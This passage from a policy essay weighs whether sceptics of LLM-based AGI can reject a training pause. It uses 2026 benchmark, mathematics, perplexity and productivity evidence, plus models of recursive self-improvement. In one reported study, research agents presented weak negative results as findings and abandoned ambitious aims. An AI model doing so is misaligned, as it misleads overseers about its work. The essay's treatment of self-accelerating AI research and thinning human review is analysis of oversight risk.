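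Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems cannot adapt to novelty. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30 percent in July, so the improvement did not depend on one company. But labs had known the format since March and could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The test games would then be new examples of a familiar kind. By Chollet's definition, a high score after that much practice might reflect skill more than intelligence.

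A sceptic can make this reply about any benchmark once models do well on it. Chollet has a better criterion: AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion, how long each new test lasts matters more than the score. AI took five years to reach the average human score on ARC-AGI-1, less than a year to do so on ARC-AGI-2, and about half a year to get most of the way through ARC-AGI-3. Chollet has since forecast AGI for around the early 2030s. He still thinks LLMs alone are not enough, but an opponent of a pause cannot cite him as believing that AGI is far off.

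### Driving and housework

After a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Elon Musk said the proof meant that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied on 22 November by returning to the example of driving (NDTV, 2026). He noted that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that robots don't come close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and he called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

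LeCun is right that nobody has built a level-5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can, in any conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells driverless rides, but only in certain areas, where its cars appear to be safer than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 show about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

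Household robots are much further behind. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but planned for a remote human operator to guide it through chores it had not learned. Ege Erdil predicts that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which suggests how modest their current abilities are.

One user replied to LeCun that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 100,000 hours. The 20-hour figure is therefore misleading, but a billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much, so the objection doesn't refute LeCun's point that people learn from far less experience.

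It is less clear that the point counts against LLMs becoming AGI. Most self-driving systems are not language models, so their slow progress is evidence about machine learning in general, including the alternatives LeCun prefers. AGI as defined here covers intellectual work, so a system that can do the work of lawyers, programmers and scientists would qualify even if it cannot drive or clean a kitchen. LeCun would need to show that the missing physical understanding also holds back intellectual work, and the 2026 results in mathematics made that harder to show.

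### The mathematics of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an LLM had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which calls this the first somewhat famous problem solved by an LLM. In September the company claimed a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released hundreds of results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said this proof would have earned a human a Fields Medal. Roberts, in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, also reports that some of the papers later had to be corrected or withdrawn.

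The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

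A Lean check can mislead if the theorem at the top of the file is not the real Riemann hypothesis, the argument contains an extra assumption, or the checking program has a bug. The Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean both examined these possibilities. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect one. On 21 November the two organisations certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

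The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised version, which applies to a wider family of functions. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute said that rigorous human understanding of the proof was still to come, and it has not decided about the prize. Alpöge has published no readable account. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was about 60,000.

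According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude worked with Alpöge, who started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument needs a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined the length of the series. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Anthropic says that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a different new result about the same function.

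Chollet's theory allows for strong results from recombining known ideas, so it matters whether the proof also contains new ones. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, though nobody had put them together before. At first glance, he thought Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much is new theory and how much uses existing techniques. Keating's and Maynard's comments appear in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026).

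If mathematicians find a new theory in the proof, the claim that these models only recombine what they know will be very hard to defend. If they find only known methods, Chollet's description may be accurate, but it will be a much weaker argument that the models are limited, because recombination will have been enough to solve a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years. It may also be enough for a great deal of other intellectual work.

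Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts without a human grader. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The judgement tasks that METR added in November also suggest such a gap. The proof is therefore weak evidence about how well models do work that requires judgement, and LeCun can accept it without contradiction while doubting that Claude understands the physical world.

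It is stronger evidence about how well anyone can predict the limits of these systems. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

### Has the predictor stopped improving?

Some sceptics made a narrower claim, that pretraining had reached a plateau. On 22 November OpenAI published a measure that tests this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports how well the company's base models, meaning models after pretraining and before any further training, predict text they have not seen. For every token in the text, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity over N tokens is the average of the negative logarithms:

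L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A perfect predictor would score 0. A model with a score of L assigns the correct token a probability of e^(−L) on average (the geometric mean). The table shows the abilities that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) lists from OpenAI's post.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
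|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37 percent | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40 percent | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47 percent | groundbreaking mathematics |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

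Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the graph confirms what he had been saying for a year. The graph supports him for 2026, but it partly supports the sceptics for the years before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. People who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore roughly right about OpenAI on this measure, but wrong to expect that the stall would last or that it would stop models from improving.

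The exact shape of the curve may be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of the measurement. The test text is also a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and a model can get better at predicting code because its developers put more code into its training data. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same text and reported 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

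Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against computing power. The current plot shows only dates, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. A training pause would stop the larger runs but let much of the improvement in methods continue.

A falling log-perplexity also cannot show that LLMs will become AGI. Pachocki considers it the best guide to progress, but he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects new ones between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Steven Byrnes, who compares LLMs to ever-stronger chess engines, could accept the whole log-perplexity curve and still expect LLMs never to gain the abilities he considers essential.

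### What still counts as a language model?

The systems that passed the sceptics' tests are quite different from the LLMs of 2023. Developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, let them reason at length and give them tools and notes. A sceptic might say that these are no longer LLMs and that their success therefore does not refute the original claim.

That defence is fairly good for a model that only predicts text. GPT-4o did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, and o3 did well only after a different kind of training. But the frontier labs no longer rely on pure text predictors alone, so "LLMs will not become AGI" may be true of those models without showing whether the systems now in training will become AGI. The claim is relevant to a pause if "LLM" means the systems that the labs actually build, but people who make it in that sense have to explain the Blender test, the ARC scores and the Riemann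 proof.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would not accept the narrow meaning of "LLM". He argues that the later techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a very large predictor. But OpenAI's own graph shows that its models improved enormously between 2023 and 2025 while the predictor barely improved. Perhaps neither the predictor nor the later techniques would have been much use without the other. In that case, whether to call the result an improved LLM or a new system with an LLM inside is largely a matter of taste.

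A rule that limits the computing power in a training run applies whether or not the system is called a language model, as long as it counts the computation in every stage, including reinforcement learning. A sceptic who expects AGI to come from an LLM combined with reinforcement learning and program search therefore has no reason to call a pause pointless.

LeCun's position does not depend on the definition of AGI in this way. He wants to replace text prediction with world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form. If AGI comes from that research and does not build on LLMs, a halt to LLM training would not delay it directly. But LeCun also argues that a child learns from more data than the largest collections of text contain. A world model that learned from that much video might need a training run so large that a limit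 on computing power would apply to it too.

A training pause is least able to prevent improvements made outside the training run. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with a different harness and no change to its weights. If the missing ability is a memory that lasts for months, and developers can supply it with software around an existing model, they could do so during a pause.

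## Do language models speed up AI research?

Someone who is sure that LLMs will never become AGI still has to ask whether they help people find whatever will.

Language models are supposed to speed up AI research through a repeating cycle. A lab trains a model that is better at programming, and its researchers use it to write and repair code in less time, so they can set up more experiments each week. Those experiments turn up more improvements in training methods, which the lab uses to train a better model. The speedup may not happen if somebody has to check the new code before anyone can rely on it, if the chips needed for experiments are all busy, or if researchers pick the wrong questions.

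### Why faster coding is not faster research

Suppose that a share f of the work goes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/k, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

When only part of a job gets faster, the time the rest takes limits the overall speedup, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes 30 percent of a researcher's time and becomes five times as fast, research takes 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 of the time it used to, so it goes only 1.3 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, research would still go only 1.43 times as fast.

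| Share of the work that gets faster | How many times faster it goes | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 5 | 1.3 |
| 30 percent | 50 | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | 5 | 1.7 |
| 67 percent | 4 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 5 | 3.6 |

The share f refers to how people spent their time before they had AI, not to the share of code that AI writes now. If a lab's people used to spend 30 percent of their time on code, the lab may therefore do research only 1.4 times faster than before, even if AI now writes every line.

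The formula holds only if people keep doing the same mix of work, and they may not. A researcher who can get an experiment coded in ten minutes may run twenty rough ones instead of spending a week designing the best one, and might learn more than the formula predicts. But the slow part of the work can also grow. Suppose that in the first example, reviewing code used to take 10 percent of the time and now takes twice as long because there is twice as much code. The job then takes 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.86 of the original time, and the speed-up falls from 1.3 to less than 1.2.

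### What happened when programmers got AI

The best evidence on coding itself comes from a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks in mature software projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of early 2025. AI made the tasks take 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

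The slowdown applies to models that are now very old and to people who already knew their code extremely well. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant today, because much of the later evidence is people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

In August 2025, METR, where Becker and his colleagues work, began a second trial with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval: 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

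METR considers these data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The data therefore left out the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. Trials of this kind are becoming hard to run as fewer people agree to work without AI.

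A company's records avoid this problem but have others. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it is added to the shared code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

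By the end, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute part of that increase, a 1.46-fold gain, to AI after removing whatever changed for everybody in the same month. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept climbing for months. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not reaching the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

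The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the usual level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Adoption raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. METR's first trial, in which experts worked on mature projects, may therefore have tested the kind of programming where AI helps least.

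None of this shows how much the extra code achieves. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

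| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with AI compared to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code produced only a 30 percent increase in finished software. Developers also published more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not increase.

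Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for a missing reviewer. To see how strong this is, let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, set both to 1 at the start, and let them count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

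(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human effort stays the same and the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent.

A research lab may lose less of the speedup from faster coding than a software company does, because it can throw away most experimental code after one use and doesn't have to package it, sell it or explain it to customers. But people in the lab still have to decide what an experiment means and what to try next, which is slow.

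### What the labs report about themselves

The largest numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

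In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower, and the first METR trial is a good reason to agree. METR (2026) had already reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

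People seem to be more cautious when they estimate AI's effect on the value of their work than on their speed. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

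One of Anthropic's examples shows how speed and value can differ. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have paid an engineer to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than that time.

In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.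 More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

The index measures who does the work, so it does not directly show how fast the work goes. If its percentages were shares of working time, and the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time while the rest took as long as before, the speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If the 64 percent on which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, the speed-up would be 1/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with LLMs helping either a little or a lot.

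Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had given its own update on automating research earlier in September. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

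How a lab allocates its computing power may be better evidence than what its staff believe. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Researchers compete for that computing power, so the company evidently thinks the models are worth what they use. However, the share may have been very small at the start.

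METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the gain. This estimate is the nearest thing to an outside check. If AI were responsible for all of the gain and made the affected work four times faster, it would have to affect two-thirds of the company's work on building a model. This is plausible, given that Claude collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work.

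### Reviewers, chips and judgement

Human review is the easiest of the bottlenecks to observe. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also commented on fewer of them. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, but the number per developer did. Neither figure would reflect unnoticed defects.

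AI development shows signs of the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent among "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once.

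Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck there too. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So a lab in a hurry can speed up research by having people check less, though they will then understand less of their own systems. An LLM sceptic would be unwise to count on human review to keep the speed-up small.

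Computing power is harder to replace. If every experiment needs a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of hours, researchers who code faster only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips. AI can shorten that queue by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and does not carry over to real training runs.

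Experiments also take up a large share of a lab's computing power. The final training runs of OpenAI's models used only an estimated 10 percent of its research and development computing power in 2024. A pause that stopped only those runs would free few chips for other work, so it would do little to speed up the search for alternatives to LLMs.

The third bottleneck is judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this twice by giving an agent the central question of an AI paper that was not yet public. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for chips, and web access. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

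The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents first proposed ideas much like those in the original papers. They then tested these ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers rejected draft after draft, often for reasons the human graders later repeated, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw almost all the same failures.

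Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Stronger models have come out since, and judgement may be improving quickly. Still, these agents could carry out an experiment but could not tell when one was worth carrying out. A figure like "80 percent of our code" does not distinguish between those two abilities.

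Evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to AI. The company collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and had several models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the work, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a model from November 2025. But in 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

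In another of the company's experiments, agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Because the agents had a score to improve, the judgements they had to make were much easier than those facing the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

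Anthropic argues that AI progress seldom depends on great insights. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. That is probably a fair description of how LLMs improve. But by saying that great insights are rare, Anthropic concedes a point to sceptics like Steven Byrnes, who think AGI requires another one.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

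Faster research brings better models, which make research faster still. Whether this process keeps accelerating depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when gains continue across a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next, so a single model that speeds up its developers' work does not qualify.

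Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the process would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, which is different from full automation. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In industries from farming to computer chips, steady progress has required ever more research.

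Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one:

r × s × g > 1.

- *r* is the return to research, the percentage by which training methods become more efficient when research effort rises by one percent.
- *s* is the proportional rise in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *g* is the number of index points that a model gains when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient.

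A model that is one point better raises research effort by s. This makes methods more efficient by r × s, which improves the next model by r × s × g points. Each round of improvement is larger than the last if r × s × g is greater than one, and smaller if it is less than one.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because the efficiency of methods and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data put g at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if s is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise a lab's research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

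To estimate the actual value of s, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the older model was released in February 2025, nobody had conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff are now four times as productive, as they reported for Mythos Preview, each point has raised productivity by ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent. That is below the threshold, and the product of the three numbers is 0.56.

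This result is sensitive to its assumptions. The first row below uses the values of Cunningham and colleagues, and each other row changes one value.

| Assumption | r × s × g |
|---|---|
| Staff are four times as productive, and methods become three times as efficient each year | 0.56 |
| Staff are only twice as productive | 0.28 |
| Staff are four times as productive but make up only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
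| Methods become ten times as efficient each year | 1.18 |

The third row is probably more realistic than the first, because AI that helps researchers does not give them more chips. The one-third figure in the third row comes from an estimate of the share of model development costs spent on salaries. The tenfold figure in the last row is also a published estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and includes improvements at every stage of training. With that figure, the loop already sustains itself. However, research effort may also have grown more than threefold, now that labs run so many coding agents, which would lower r again.

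Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think s is rising. Their calculation supports the view that the loop was not sustaining itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

Data from actual work are mixed. METR's November estimate shows that research at Anthropic has accelerated, but the cause could be that the lab keeps adding staff and chips. In Ramez Naam's figures, OpenAI's models improved much more slowly at real internal tasks than benchmark trends predict, as one would expect if each gain in the models led to a smaller gain in their successors.

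Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training involves two processes whose costs add up, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Once that process costs almost nothing, further improvements to it barely reduce the total cost, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to help with the next obstacle. The spurts might also be limited to tasks that a program can check, like coding and mathematics.

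One of the possible obstacles matters especially for a pause. Many improvements in methods have paid off mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model's capability C depends on the efficiency of methods A and the computing power used for training T:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If T stops growing, C cannot rise above T², however good the methods become. If this bound holds, a limit on the size of training runs would eventually stop the whole loop, including the part driven by algorithmic progress. Developers could still find better methods for large models, but they couldn't use them until the pause ended. They would then use them all at once, and capabilities would jump. If improvements instead work equally well at every size, the loop could continue on models below the limit.

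### Which version of the claim survives?

"LLMs do not speed up AI research" could mean that they give no help, modest help, or help that does not compound.

The claim that language models do not help is no longer believable. It rests mostly on METR's trial from early 2025. Later studies have weaker designs, but nearly all of their estimates point towards a gain, and the people who refused to give up AI for $50 an hour presumably benefited from it.

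It is still reasonable to think that language models give research as a whole modest help. Programmers at one well-equipped company became perhaps one and a half times as productive, developers on GitHub released 30 percent more software, and the best agents failed at both of the open-ended research projects in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. This view fits Anthropic less well. If AI was the main reason its progress doubled in a year, the company is getting more than modest help.

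Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate supports the claim that language models' help with AI research does not compound, but by a margin that a different choice of published inputs would erase.

Neither of the last two claims makes a pause pointless, because help from models can matter even if it doesn't compound. In the row of the table where the three numbers multiply to only 0.19, each index point raises research effort by 2.9 percent. Frontier models gain about 15 points a year, so after a year of normal training, research effort would be about 1.5 times what it would be with today's models. If Anthropic's staff are really twice as productive rather than four times, the multiple would be about 1.2. A one-year pause would give up that gain, but researchers would keep all the help they get from existing models.

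These figures are for labs that improve LLMs and may not fully apply to the search for something else, but part of the help surely does. People who build world models also write code, run experiments and repair training runs that crash, and agents are good at all of this. If such work takes half of their time and goes five times faster, they will test their ideas 1.7 times as fast. Agents have not shown that they can supply the ideas. But LLMs would make almost no difference only if the search for AGI consisted almost entirely of waiting for an idea that nobody has had, and future models remained bad at having it. Such waits do happen, and belief propagation could have been published twenty years earlier than it was. But researchers usually find out which of their ideas are good by testing them, and agents make that testing faster.

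## How sure must one be of the two beliefs to reject a pause?

Few people are certain that AGI is far off or that LLMs do nothing to bring it closer. For someone who thinks each belief is only likely, whether to reject a pause depends on how the two probabilities combine and on the downsides of a pause.

### Four combinations

In this table, "near" means within about ten years, and LLMs "bring AGI closer" if they become AGI or speed up the research that leads to it.

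| AGI is | LLMs bring it closer | Someone with roughly this view | What follows for a training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| near | yes | Kokotajlo, Amodei | It would buy time when time is short. Whether that is worth the cost remains open. |
| near | no | Chollet | It would not delay AGI, and might hasten it. |
| far | yes | Erdil | It would delay AGI, but people could wait and pause later. |
| far | no | LeCun | It could only help against harm from systems short of AGI. |

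Chollet is an imperfect example. He said in 2024 that LLMs had set AGI back, but he made his forecast of AGI in the early 2030s later, and may have softened the earlier claim by then. A better example is hard to find, because most people who expect AGI soon expect it because of what LLMs can do.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued for the last row, though his own forecast of 2030 for expert-level AI is late only compared with forecasts of 2027. He noted that labs pay for huge amounts of practice material to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He reasoned that this spending would be wasted if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they were not, AGI was not imminent. He also found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn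 would discover the algorithm for AGI, which people have sought for most of a century.

The spending is weak evidence, since a lab can profit from teaching a model Excel this year even if it expects models that learn better next year. The Riemann proof has also weakened Patel's other argument, because crucial steps came from a model that doesn't learn like a child. But a new learning algorithm is harder to check than a proof, because someone has to train a system with it and see what happens.

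### A threshold for pausing

Let q be the probability that AGI is near and LLMs bring it closer, as in the first row of the table. Let B1 be the benefit of a pause in that case, B0 its benefit in all the other cases together, and C its cost. The expected benefit is qB1 + (1 − q)B0. A pause is worth its cost if this is greater than C, which means, as long as B1 is larger than B0, that

q > (C − B0) / (B1 − B0).

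All three quantities are in percentage points of catastrophe risk, so that they can be compared. If a pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent, B1 is 2. C is the increase in catastrophe risk that would be as bad as the pause's harms, such as delayed medicines. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| B1 | B0 | C | A pause pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
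| 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 14 percent |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1 | 52 percent |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 percent |
| 10 | −0.1 | 1 | 11 percent |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | no value is high enough |

To reject the low-cost pause in the top row, an opponent has to be at least 86 percent sure that at least one of the two beliefs is true. If the cost rises to 1 and the benefits stay the same, 48 percent is enough. Someone who is 70 percent sure that AGI is far off, and has no doubt that LLMs lead to it, has a q of 30 percent and should therefore accept the low-cost pause but reject the one with a cost of 1.

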